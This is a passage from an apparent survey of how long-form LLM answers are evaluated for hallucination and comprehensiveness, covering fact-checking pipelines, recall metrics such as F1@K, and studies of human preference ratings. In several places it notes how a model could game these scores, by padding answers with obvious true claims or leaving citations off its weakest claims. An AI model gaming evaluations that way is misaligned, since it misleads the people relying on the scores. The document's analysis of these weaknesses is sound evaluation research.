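| DeepFact-Eval | 12% | about 76% | 15% |
| GPT-Researcher | 1% | about 22% | 2% |

The same report could thus appear mostly invented or almost flawless. These error rates come from difficult sentences, many with planted errors, and SAFE would do far better on encyclopedia facts. Researchers therefore can't use a checker's error rates on one kind of answer to correct its results on another.

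### Where the pipeline goes wrong

SAFE and VeriScore flag so many supported sentences mainly because they tend to label a sentence "unsupported" when a search finds nothing. In a deep research report, the evidence for a sentence may be spread across a whole paper, so an empty search is only weak evidence that the sentence is false. GPT-Researcher makes the opposite mistake and accepts sources as support when they are merely on the same topic.

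In *DeepResearchEval*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have their checker label each statement Right if the evidence supports it, Wrong if the evidence contradicts it, and Unknown if there is too little evidence. This separates failed searches from factual errors. But their headline score is the share of all statements labelled Right, so an Unknown lowers it as much as a Wrong. The best system, Manus, scored 82.3%, and the other 17.7% is not an error rate because it combines Wrong and Unknown statements.

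Finding a source that supports a claim doesn't prove the claim is correct either. The Saxenda guides disagree about missed doses, for example, so the verdict on a claim about them would depend on which guide the search found first. Huang and colleagues warn that a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, so they check claims against the wider literature.

Other errors arise before the search, when the answer is split into claims. The Saxenda answer scored 71% or 83% depending on how an evaluator counted its two false sentences. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by judging whole sentences, but they count a sentence as unsupported if any part of it is, which makes hallucination rates look higher. If 5% of claims are false, independently of one another, and each sentence contains three claims, about 14% of sentences will fail.

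Claims can also lose their context. A programming answer may define a function and use it a few lines later. A checker that searches for the function's name alone would find nothing and could report the function as invented. Fan and colleagues therefore give their judge the whole answer when the question is about programming.

Conversely, checking each claim separately can miss an error that depends on several claims together. "The usual dose of Saxenda is 3 mg a day" and "after a missed dose, take the next one as usual" are both true, so a checker that takes them one at a time will pass both. But a patient who has gone four days without the drug and reads both will conclude that they should inject the full 3 mg, which is too much after such a gap.

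A model can lower its hallucination rate by adding obvious truths, without removing any errors. If two of ten claims are false, the rate is 20%. Adding ten true claims such as "Saxenda is a prescription drug" lowers it to 10%. Fan and colleagues argue that their method limits the effect of answer length because they check a random sample of five claims from each answer. This keeps the number of claims constant but not their difficulty, since a sample from a padded answer will tend to include padding. Scores such as F1@K, which also require a certain amount of correct content, address a different part of the problem.

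Many evaluations of research reports skip the open search and check only whether each cited page supports the sentence that cites it, so claims without a citation go unchecked. HalluHard has a similar gap. It asks models to cite sources for their factual claims, but its judge extracts only claims that come with a reference. A model that left the citations off its weakest claims would get a better score.

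Wang and colleagues designed *DeepResearchEval* to close this gap. They divide each report into segments and extract every checkable statement, such as one involving a number, date, event or person, whether or not it has a citation. An agent then searches the web for evidence, using the surrounding segment and the original task as context. They applied this method to 900 reports, 100 from each of nine commercial systems. Manus had the highest share of statements labelled Right but came second to last in a separate rating of report quality, with 5.95 out of 10. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the highest quality rating, 8.51, and was also among the best on facts, so the two criteria don't always conflict.

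### Checking against a document or against the model itself

Evaluators can avoid an open-ended search for evidence by supplying it themselves. In FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in 2024, the model receives a long document and must answer a request using only that document. Model judges first disqualify answers that don't properly address the request, so an evasive answer can't pass just because it makes no unsupported claims. They then check whether the document supports everything in the answer, and a single unsupported claim fails the whole answer.

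The company Vectara has published a leaderboard of this type since 2023. Its detection model had limitations, and *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes an additional judge, FaithJudge, which uses a pool of human-annotated hallucinations. FaithJudge covers summaries, answers to questions and text written from data.

Checking an answer against a supplied document avoids false alarms caused by failed searches. But the check doesn't test whether the document is correct, and it penalizes the model for true statements that aren't in the document. Fan and colleagues also argue that such tests partly measure how well a model follows instructions, because it is told to use only the given text.

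Another method, SelfCheckGPT (2023), needs no external evidence. It samples several answers to the same question from a model and compares them. Facts that the model has learned well should recur, while invented details should vary. The method takes little effort and helps pick out claims that deserve a proper check.

Comparing a model's answers to the same question can't detect a mistake that the model makes consistently. A model that learned about missed doses from the 2014 Saxenda guide might give the same outdated advice every time. A claim's absence from the other answers is also weak evidence against it, because one long answer may cover side effects and another storage. The question also has to be asked in a separate conversation each time, so that the model can't see its earlier answers. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first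 reply came up again later in the same conversation.

### Current rates and their denominators

HalluHard has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. Fan and colleagues checked up to 1,500 claims per model in each of the first three subjects. A claim counts as hallucinated if its reference is wrong or doesn't support what the model wrote. For programming, they counted answers instead of claims, and an answer fails if it contains an invented package, import or function.

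| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law (% of claims) | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research (% of claims) | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medicine (% of claims) | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming (% of answers) | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Published average (%) | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

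The published average combines hallucination rates counted per claim with rates counted per answer. Across the three subjects scored by claim, the rates with web search are 30.6% for Claude and 45.7% for GPT-5.2, a gap of 15 points, compared with 8 in the published average. Newer models have since replaced both.

Some of the claims counted in these figures may be true but cite a source that doesn't support them, so the figures don't mean that a third or more of what the models wrote was false. On the research questions, Claude with web search gave a wrong reference for only 7.0% of claims, but for 29.5% the cited source didn't support the content. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the judge could open but the models couldn't open from the links they found.

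The choice between measuring the error rate per claim and per answer matters more as answers get longer. If an answer makes 40 claims and each independently has a 98% chance of being correct, the chance that the whole answer is free of errors is 0.98^40, or about 45%. A 2% error rate per claim therefore means an error rate of about 55% per answer. For 95% of such answers to be free of errors, each claim would need a 99.87% chance of being correct.

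The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. A checker that wrongly flags 10% of true claims will flag at least one claim in 57% of flawless answers with eight claims. This may partly explain why the claim-by-claim check in *When Rubrics Fail* flagged more than half of the original medical answers.

OpenAI reported a similar divergence in April 2026 in the system card for GPT-5.5, the document on testing and safety published with the model. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer. Taken literally, the 23% implies that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct on these prompts, so OpenAI may mean that the share of false claims fell by 23%. In the 40-claim example, a 23% fall would lower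 the share of answers containing an error by only 3% if answers grew to about 50 claims.

Real errors are not independent, though. Figures for GPT-5, from 2025, give an idea of how far off the simple calculation can be. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* has both denominators:

| Model | Incorrect claims (%) | Answers with a major incorrect claim (%) | Correct claims per answer |
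|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 20.6 | 6.8 |

If errors were independent, about 29% of GPT-5-thinking's answers would contain at least one incorrect claim. The reported figure is 4.8%, partly because it counts only major errors and probably also because errors cluster in a few answers. The two columns differ in which errors they count as well as in their denominators, so comparing GPT-5-thinking's two percentages doesn't show how much the choice of denominator matters.

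OpenAI's later system cards use deliberately difficult prompts. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, OpenAI used a model judge with web access to check answers to three sets of prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations that users had flagged for errors, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. It measured both the share of claims with an error and the share of answers with at least one. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's were over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% lower on the other two sets.

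For September's GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI measured the share of answers with errors. The evaluation in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers only conversations that users had flagged, and it checks whether the new answer contains any factual error and whether it repeats the error the user reported. OpenAI found substantially fewer errors with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when the models had little time to reason.

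Testing on flagged conversations somewhat favours new models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *GPT 5.5* that an older model, by definition, failed in these conversations, so a new model that is no better overall should still get some of them right. Flagged conversations are a reasonable way to check whether known problems persist, but they can't show how often a typical ChatGPT answer contains an error.

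Some figures with similar names don't belong in this comparison because they measure different things. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a fabrication rate of 4.2%, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but this rate appears to cover false statements the model makes about its own abilities. Short-answer tests such as AA-Omniscience measure how often a model guesses when it can't correctly answer a question about a single fact.

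## Measuring comprehensiveness without a reference answer

Omissions are harder to check than false claims because the evaluator first has to decide what the answer should have contained. A doctor can list the facts required in an answer about a missed dose of Saxenda, but thousands of true facts would fit "Tell me about George Washington", and no authority determines which ones belong. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on training models to be accurate, calls it infeasible to define the complete set of expected facts for open-ended writing. Researchers therefore use substitutes for a list of required facts, and each favours a different kind of answer.

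### A target number of facts

The cheapest substitute is a number. The evaluator picks a target, K, and any answer with at least K correct claims gets full marks for recall, whatever the claims are about. The measure came with SAFE, the Google-based checker, in 2024. If an answer makes T claims and S of them are correct, then:

> precision = S ÷ T

> Recall@K = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K

> F1@K = 2 × precision × Recall@K ÷ (precision + Recall@K)

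F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which lies closer to the lower one. An answer with no correct claims scores 0.

Suppose answer X makes 20 claims, of which 19 are correct, and answer Y makes 60, of which 48 are correct. Y has 29 more correct claims than X and 11 more false ones.

| Target K | F1@K of answer X | F1@K of answer Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.89 | X |
| 30 | 0.76 | 0.89 | Y |
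| 60 | 0.48 | 0.80 | Y |

X wins if K is 22 or less, and Y wins if K is 23 or more. For biographies, *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) used a target of 26, which would favour Y, while *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used 20, which would favour X.

K therefore implicitly sets how much comprehensiveness counts. For an answer with fewer than K correct claims, the formula simplifies to 2S ÷ (T + K), so one more claim raises the expected score if its chance of being correct is more than half the current F1@K. At K = 60, answer X scores 0.475, so adding guesses with a one-in-four chance of being correct would raise its expected score. GAMUT's penalty for contradictions discourages such guesses. Once an answer has K correct claims, recall can't rise, and an extra claim helps only if it is about as likely to be correct as the claims already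 there.

The target, K, usually comes from the answers of the models under test. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the answers of 16 models, which gave values from 11 for everyday ChatGPT prompts to 32 for LongFact. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the same metric but describes K as the median number of supported claims, which is lower whenever models make mistakes. A wordy group of models raises the target for every model under both definitions. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group could shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

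Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs and can penalise short, direct answers. In their results, a version of GPT-3.5 that averaged 16 sentences per answer scored 56.0, while a later version that averaged fewer than nine scored 43.5. They attribute the difference to recall.

Counting facts also ignores their content. SAFE extracted four overlapping claims from one sentence about Longwood House, Napoleon's last home: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Five sentences like that would reach a target of 20. VeriScore, Song and colleagues' checker, extracts claims more carefully, but Amatya and colleagues found that it still gives credit for repeated and irrelevant ones. An answer about Saxenda could make 20 true claims about the drug's storage and manufacturer, leave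 out the three-day rule, and get perfect recall. *Only Say What You Know* labels this recall score "helpfulness", although the formula doesn't depend on what the person asked.

### Facts gathered from retrieved sources

Evaluators can instead build a list for each question from documents. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, assume that a set of texts, such as the top search results, contains all the key information on a question. An answer's comprehensiveness is then the share of relevant facts in those texts that it includes. They built three versions of the measure, all of which rely on language models:

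- The entailment version splits the answer and the texts into single statements and discards those from the texts that have little to do with the question. A model then compares the remaining statements in pairs. A fact from the texts counts as covered if something in the answer entails it, directly or through a chain of other statements.
- The question-and-answer version has a model write questions about the material, answer each one separately from the answer and from every text, and compare the results.
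- The end-to-end version gives a model the question, the texts and the answer together, and asks it to list the covered and the missing facts.

If the answer contains 20 statements and the texts contain 60 relevant ones, the entailment version requires the model to judge 5,940 relations. The model also judges each pair without the surrounding text, which leads to mistakes.

To test the three versions on answers with known gaps, the researchers used two datasets of contradictory passages. Each response reflects a known part of the material, so they could estimate what completeness score it should get. The best end-to-end version had a match rate of 0.85 with these expectations, and the best question-and-answer version had 0.81. The researchers also checked 50 outputs of each version by hand. The end-to-end lists were error-free in 88% of cases, compared with 66% for question-and-answer and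 48% for entailment.

The end-to-end method, the simplest, may have a smaller lead than its score suggests. An output counts as correct only if it contains no mistakes, and this method produces coarser lists, which leave fewer chances for error. It was also more sensitive to the choice of model. With long passages, some models failed to recognize a fact from the text when the answer worded it differently.

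Dejl and colleagues then scored five models on 500 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, with three web texts per question. Both of the better versions ranked gpt-oss-120b first and Qwen 2.5 72B last. But gpt-oss-120b covered 83% of the relevant facts under the end-to-end version and 71% under the question-and-answer version, which breaks the texts into more facts, so a comprehensiveness percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

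Unlike a target number, a list built from documents shows the evaluator which facts are missing. If the sources disagree, an answer that gives only one side also loses marks. But any faults in the sources, such as outdated advice, carry over to the list. Dejl and colleagues warn that an answer can lose marks for leaving out misinformation.

### Matching the answer to the list

Once there is a list of facts, an evaluator still has to decide which of them the answer contains. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) presents a method for this step only, taking the list as given. One of its examples is a question about influential European film directors. An answer that credits *8½* to "Il Maestro" covers Federico Fellini without naming him, while an answer that mentions Ingmar Bergman's son does not cover Bergman.

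LongRecall splits the answer into self-contained facts. For each fact on the list, it picks the few facts in the answer with the most similar wording and asks a model whether they entail it, alone or together. If they don't, it searches again by meaning, so that it can match "car" with "automobile", and repeats the check.

The researchers labelled 80 pairs of facts from each of two datasets, and Llama 3.3 70B agreed well with their majority verdicts, with kappas of 0.87 and 0.82. They then used Llama's labels to grade LongRecall on a larger sample. On questions whose answers are lists of names, LongRecall using Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score, which balances false matches against missed ones, of 0.86. The same model scored 0.52 when it matched everything in a single prompt.

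On ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions answered in paragraphs, the gap was narrower, at 0.53 to 0.42. A version using Qwen 2.5 did slightly better overall on this set but found only 44% of the facts that the answers covered. Since 74% of its matches were right, it would report only about 60% as many covered facts as the labels do, making long answers in ordinary prose look much less complete than they are.

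The single prompt did well in Dejl and colleagues' tests but badly in Ardestani and colleagues', probably largely because the lists of facts were so long. One of Ardestani and colleagues' datasets averages 108 correct answers per question. With so much text in one prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash often matched a reference fact to itself instead of to anything in the answer. It is also an old model, and current ones may do better.

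Human and model judgments also differ on what counts as covering a fact. One answer correctly described where the town of Pittston is but left out Luzerne County, which the reference mentioned. The human annotators accepted this as a match, but the models rejected it. People were more lenient in most of the disagreements, so a model judge will tend to report more omissions than a person would.

### Weighting facts by relevance and salience

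Scoring an answer against a list of equally weighted facts can understate the omission of the most important one. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and then remove the most important information from each answer. On questions with a single answer, such as the number of planets in the solar system, factual precision barely changed, from 82.6% to 82.8%. Recall fell from 27.7% to 19.1% over all the listed facts, and from 52.4% to 27.5% over only the facts that GPT-4o had labelled vital.

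The removals took out more than intended, leaving the altered answers to these questions with about a quarter fewer claims. That alone can't explain why vital recall almost halved. On open-ended questions, the answers lost 31% of their claims and 27% of their vital recall, about what cutting any third of the text might do. The experiment supports counting only vital facts when a question has one answer, but provides little evidence about biographies.

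Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, give each fact a weight instead of dividing facts into vital and other. Their system retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts and merges duplicates. A model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how directly it helps answer the question, and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The ratings become a weighted recall score:

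> importance = α × (relevance − 1) ÷ 4 + β × (salience − 1) ÷ 4

> weighted recall = total importance of the covered facts ÷ total importance of all the facts

Weights increase the penalty for a serious omission, but enough minor facts can still offset it. With α and β both set to 1, the three-day rule for Saxenda might get two ratings of 5 and an importance of 2, while a background fact with two ratings of 2 would have an importance of 0.5. If the list consists of the rule and four such background facts, an answer with only the rule gets a weighted recall of 50%, up from 20% without weights. But an answer with all four background facts and no rule also gets 50%. If the list included one more background fact, the answer that omits the safety rule could score higher.

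The two ratings may also overlap more than their definitions suggest. The instructions to the model describe salience as how important a sentence is "for answering the query", which is close to relevance. Jafari and colleagues do not report comparing the ratings with human judgement.

They compared how well six models covered the most important fact, the top five facts and the whole list, and concluded that models cover the most important facts better than the full list. This is plausible and, if true, good for readers. Their other main claim, that models do much better on precision than on recall, fits their own results less well, since three of the six models had higher recall than precision on LongFact.

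The absolute scores also look too low. No model had more than 14.1% of its biographical claims supported, whereas a 2025 study that used broader searches found more than 90% of the claims in GPT-4o's biographies correct. Jafari and colleagues tested smaller or cheaper models, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. Their system gathered an average of only about 11 facts per biography, probably too few to support most true claims.

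### Lists written by models

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, criticise a fixed K because it can overestimate coverage on simple questions and underestimate it on complex ones. Their alternative, FactRBench, has a list of facts for every question. For 649 questions that people had put to chatbots, they collected answers from four models and kept every fact that a web search supported. For another 447 questions, from Reddit forums such as r/askscience, they took the facts from highly rated human answers. They then measured the recall of 12 models, including the four that had supplied facts:

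| Model | Supplied facts for the list? | Recall of the models' facts (%) | Rank | Recall of the human facts (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 77.1 | 1 | 16.5 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Yes | 70.7 | 2 | 17.5 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 69.4 | 3 | 15.9 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 68.4 | 4 | 13.8 | 9 |
| Mistral 123B | No | 67.3 | 5 | 16.6 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | No | 64.1 | 6 | 16.3 | 6 |

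The four supplier models take the first four places on the list they helped to write. On the human list their ranks are more spread out, and Llama drops to ninth. Liu and colleagues mark the suppliers' scores as possibly inflated. The two sets contain different questions, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure any inflation, and the leading models may be better at the chatbot questions.

The human list is also biased, but in the other direction, because it combines the facts from, on average, nearly three people's answers to each question. Any one of them would probably have missed much of what the others wrote, so a recall of 17% doesn't mean that models leave out five-sixths of what a reader needs.

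Besides favouring particular models, circularity hides omissions that the models share. A fact that none of the four models knew can't appear on the list, so no model loses marks for omitting it. Models trained on similar text may all leave out the same warning, and their combined list will then make every answer look more complete than it is. Checking each fact against the web removes false entries but doesn't add missing ones.

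Source documents help because they can contain facts that the model can't supply itself. In Wanner and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o wrote the answers, altered them, drew up the lists of facts, labelled the vital ones and did the grading. But the lists came from documents rather than from the model's memory, so its unaltered answers to single-answer questions covered only about half of the facts it had labelled vital. GPT-4o's labels still determined which facts in the documents counted as important, and Wanner and colleagues warn that such labels can reinforce a model's biases about importance.

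### What longer answers add

All these measures give longer answers more chances to score. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied whether the additional text is accurate. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. Their checker looked up each claim on Wikipedia and, if that failed, on Google. It agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of 786 claims.

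As the requested length rose from 100 to 500 words, the precision of the biographies fell from 94.5% to 90.5%, and that of the descriptions from 98.1% to 96.9%. If the number of claims grows in step with the number of words, the 500-word biography has about 4.8 times as many correct claims as the 100-word one and 8.6 times as many false ones, and roughly nine in ten of the added claims are correct. That trade-off might suit someone who wants a full account of a person's life, but not someone who will act on every sentence.

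Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the fall, one of which is that errors cause further errors. Within an answer, the claim right after a false one was slightly more likely to be false, with a correlation of about 0.1, but there was no clear effect on later claims. They also planted errors in the opening sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let GPT-4o continue. Precision in the rest of the biography was 91.2% after the altered opening and 90.8% after the original.

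Another explanation is that the model becomes less accurate as the preceding text gets longer. To test this, the researchers asked the model to write a section of varying length on a person's early or personal life, followed by 200 words on their career. The career section was about 92.5% correct whether the section before it was short or long.

The remaining possibility was that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. GPT-4o wrote 400 words either on a single topic, such as a person's early life, or divided between two topics. Across the same pairs of topics, precision was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher for the divided answers. For early life and personal life, it rose from 82.5% to 85.4%. Total length was the same, so the difference must come from how much the model had to write about each topic.

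This is good evidence for exhaustion, but some of the measured fall may come from true claims that the checker couldn't find online and so counted as errors. The facts a model reaches last are often obscure, which makes them harder to find. Zhao and colleagues also tested only GPT-4o, and a model that searches the web while writing can find more facts.

Longer answers are more comprehensive when the model still has relevant facts to add, as GPT-4 did in K-QA. When it has no more, the extra length can bring filler or errors. When asked for 400 words on the early life of the actor Doug Sheehan, GPT-4o described the "vibrant and culturally rich environment" of Southern California and said that he was exposed to the entertainment industry from a young age. A 200-word biography of an Indian judge included an incorrect year for his promotion to chief justice, an error that was not in the 100-word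 version.

Jafari and colleagues' results on LongFact show that making more claims can add little coverage. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and covered 44.4% of the listed facts, while GPT-4o mini made about 38 and covered 42.6%. Gemini's precision was ten points lower.

### Which facts should count

The main argument for counting every true fact is that nobody has to judge which facts are important, and the argument against it is that it rewards filler. Zhao and colleagues left a relevance check out of their method because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers, and Song and colleagues object that SAFE's relevance check throws out claims worth verifying. Amatya and colleagues, who tested small models based on Llama 3.1 8B, found true but irrelevant claims in about two-fifths of long answers. Filtering out these claims lowered precision by 4 to 7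 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general questions. Those are upper limits, because when two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, only 55% of the claims the filter had removed were irrelevant. Part of the dispute is over what "relevant" means, since a claim can be on topic and still not answer the question.

An example from *VeriFact* shows why it isn't enough for facts to be true and on topic. When asked why English was not the official language of the United States, Llama 3.1 70B confirmed that it wasn't but gave no reason. Every claim was correct, and the answer scored 34% on recall, which measures completeness, even though it didn't address the "why". A measure that counted only important facts would have given it close to zero.

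But importance is hard to determine for open-ended questions. Wanner and colleagues concede that nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more in a biography than their birthplace or achievements, and they leave open where numerical weights should come from. Some questions have no required facts. Liu and colleagues excluded requests such as the ten best restaurants in Tokyo because they couldn't compile a complete list. The flexible lists that Chen and colleagues use in GAMUT allow for such questions, but someone still has to decide how many items are enough.

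The strictest standard would judge an answer by what the particular asker needs, but none of these measures can apply it because they use only the question. For example, two patients may ask the same question about missed Saxenda doses when only one of them has gone several days without the drug and needs the three-day rule. An evaluator who can't tell them apart has to require the facts that either patient would need, which makes the list of required facts longer and favours longer answers. A model could reply with a question about how many days the patient has missed. The patient's answer would settle which facts they need, but the model's reply would have zero recall because it contains no claims.

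## What people reward when they compare long answers

Evaluators can ask people to choose between two answers instead of checking each answer against a list of required facts. These choices show which answer people preferred but not why, so researchers have tried to find the reasons by asking raters to explain their choices, comparing ratings with a separate record of errors, and fitting statistical models to large numbers of votes.

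### Reasons in the raters' own words

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 freelance experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history. The experts compared 140 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit, spent 15 to 30 minutes on each pair, and justified each choice in a paragraph. In 75 of the pairs, GPT-3 wrote one answer and a Reddit user wrote the other. To compare experts with non-experts, the researchers read 50 of these justifications and 50 from WebGPT, an earlier project in which crowd workers compared answers with the help of retrieved documents. They noted which qualities the raters mentioned and which decided the choice.

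Experts mentioned factuality in 36 of their 50 justifications, and crowd workers in 20. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the experts' justifications and 6 of the crowd workers'. Crowd workers more often based their choice on conciseness and specific detail, which a reader can judge without knowing the subject. Ease of understanding decided the choice most often in both groups, even though experts mentioned factuality more than any other quality.

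A difference of 12 to 6 could easily be due to chance in samples this small. The two groups also judged different questions, and the experts wrote about three times as much, so they had more room to mention everything. The difference in factuality is too large to be due to chance, though longer justifications may account for some of it.

One expert preferred GPT-3's answer to a human's because it was more complete. The question was why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. GPT-3's answer covered hormonal and environmental causes, while the human answer offered a single theory. The environmental cause was that the top of the head gets more sun, which is doubtful at best, so the extra material the expert rewarded may have been wrong. The expert also pointed out that both answers left out genetics.

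Experts often disagreed with one another. In fields with several experts, agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues do not regard the disagreement as a failure by the experts, who could see the same strengths and weaknesses but weigh them differently.

Agreement was lower still when Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison with GPT-4 on 698 questions. Agreement averaged 0.36 on a scale similar to kappa, and was 0.01 in physics. The experts chose GPT-4's answer over the Reddit user's 80.7% of the time. They also highlighted the faults in each answer, and found most of the content accurate and relevant but often incomplete. GPT-4 sometimes invented web links, but it evidently lost few comparisons because of them.

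### Errors that raters miss

People's stated reasons for preferring an answer may not be their real ones. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) avoided this problem by using two groups of crowd workers. One group marked 900 texts for ten types of error, and the other rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and only the guides closely resemble long-form answers.

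The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of information in the prompt lowered it much less.

Raters might have noticed the factual errors and not minded them, or they might not have noticed. A second experiment points to the latter. Hosking and colleagues had models write some texts cautiously and others assertively. Crowd workers looked for errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers carefully checked about 60 texts in each style themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of texts with a factual error were:

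| Style | Found by crowd workers (%) | Found by the researchers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Normal | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The crowd workers found the most errors in the cautious texts and the fewest in the assertive ones, the reverse of what the researchers found. Cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. With about 60 texts per style, the gap between normal and assertive in the last column is only two or three texts. The gap between the columns is much harder to dismiss, because crowd workers reported less than a tenth of the researchers' error rate in assertive texts.

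Raters also struggled to judge one quality at a time. Hosking and colleagues included some texts that a model had written for a different prompt, which made them irrelevant but no less accurate. Crowd workers still marked them down for factual errors and self-contradiction. The researchers suspect that people form a quick overall impression that influences each separate judgement.

In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025) showed 99 American adults pairs of fact-checking articles of similar length, one by a professional fact-checker and one by a language model, without mentioning AI. About 62% preferred the models' articles for clarity, and about as many preferred them for completeness and for persuasiveness. The models' articles may really have been better in all three ways, since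 nobody counted the facts in them. But Zhou and colleagues think a tidy structure and neutral tone can make an article seem complete. If so, high ratings for completeness may partly reflect readability.

### What raters are told to value

Instructions can change what an overall rating measures. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, some crowd workers checked for errors before giving an overall score. Their scores tracked the errors more closely than those of workers who rated only overall quality.

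Companies that pay for preference data can tell raters what to prioritize. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes the guidelines for a set of comparisons that NVIDIA commissioned. Raters had to consider first whether an answer followed the instructions in the prompt, then its correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. They were to search the internet if they were unsure of a fact, and to choose "much better" when one answer was correct and the other was not. If two answers were otherwise tied, they were to choose the shorter one.

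These guidelines rank correctness far above readability, but they don't separate hallucination from comprehensiveness, since they also count an incomplete answer as less correct than a complete one. For the Saxenda question, the short answer is incomplete and the full answer contains a dangerous error. The guidelines have no rule for which failing is worse, so two careful raters could follow them and choose different answers.

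The raters agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. Wang and colleagues raised kappa to 0.843 by keeping the three most similar ratings of each pair and discarding the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart. They then raised it to 0.878 by removing pairs with no clear winner. Much of this rise is automatic, because the procedure removes disagreement. It may also remove many of the pairs in which one answer is more accurate and the other more complete, which are the pairs needed to learn how people weigh the two.

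### LFQA-HP-1M

Most public preference data comes from people who received no such guidelines. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) combines 1.3 million comparisons of answers to about 300,000 questions. At most about 4% of these come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, and the collection that Xu and colleagues released. The rest come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where people voted on individual answers without necessarily comparing them. For these, an answer counts as preferred over another if it was posted later and still had a higher score.

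A model kept only the questions that needed a detailed, objective explanation. It dropped requests for personal advice, so the dataset largely leaves out questions where the right answer depends on the asker's circumstances.

To find out what predicts people's choices, Jahan and colleagues drew a sample of 5,074 pairs, about 70% of them from the forums. They scored every answer on nine features and fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the chance that people prefer answer A from the differences between the two answers' scores:

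> log-odds of A winning = 0.59 × difference in coherence + 0.41 × difference in completeness + 0.05 × difference in factuality + …

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that A wins divided by the chance that it loses. A value of 0 means an even chance. The full set of weights is:

| Feature | How the researchers measured it | Listed range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Rating by a language model | 1–5 | 0.59 |
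| Completeness | Rating by a language model | 1–5 | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | Lexical density (share of content words) | 0–1 | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | Detection by a language model | 0 or 1 | 0.12 |
| Fluency | Rating by a language model | 1–3 | 0.09 |
| Factuality | VeriScore | 0–1 | 0.05 |
| Specificity | Classifier developed on company earnings calls | 0, 1 or 2 | 0.04 |
| Grammar | Grammar-checking software | 1–5 | −0.04 |
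| Relevance | Rating by a language model | 1–5 | −0.31 |

The weight on coherence is about eleven times the weight on factuality, but there are several reasons not to conclude that people care eleven times as much about coherence.

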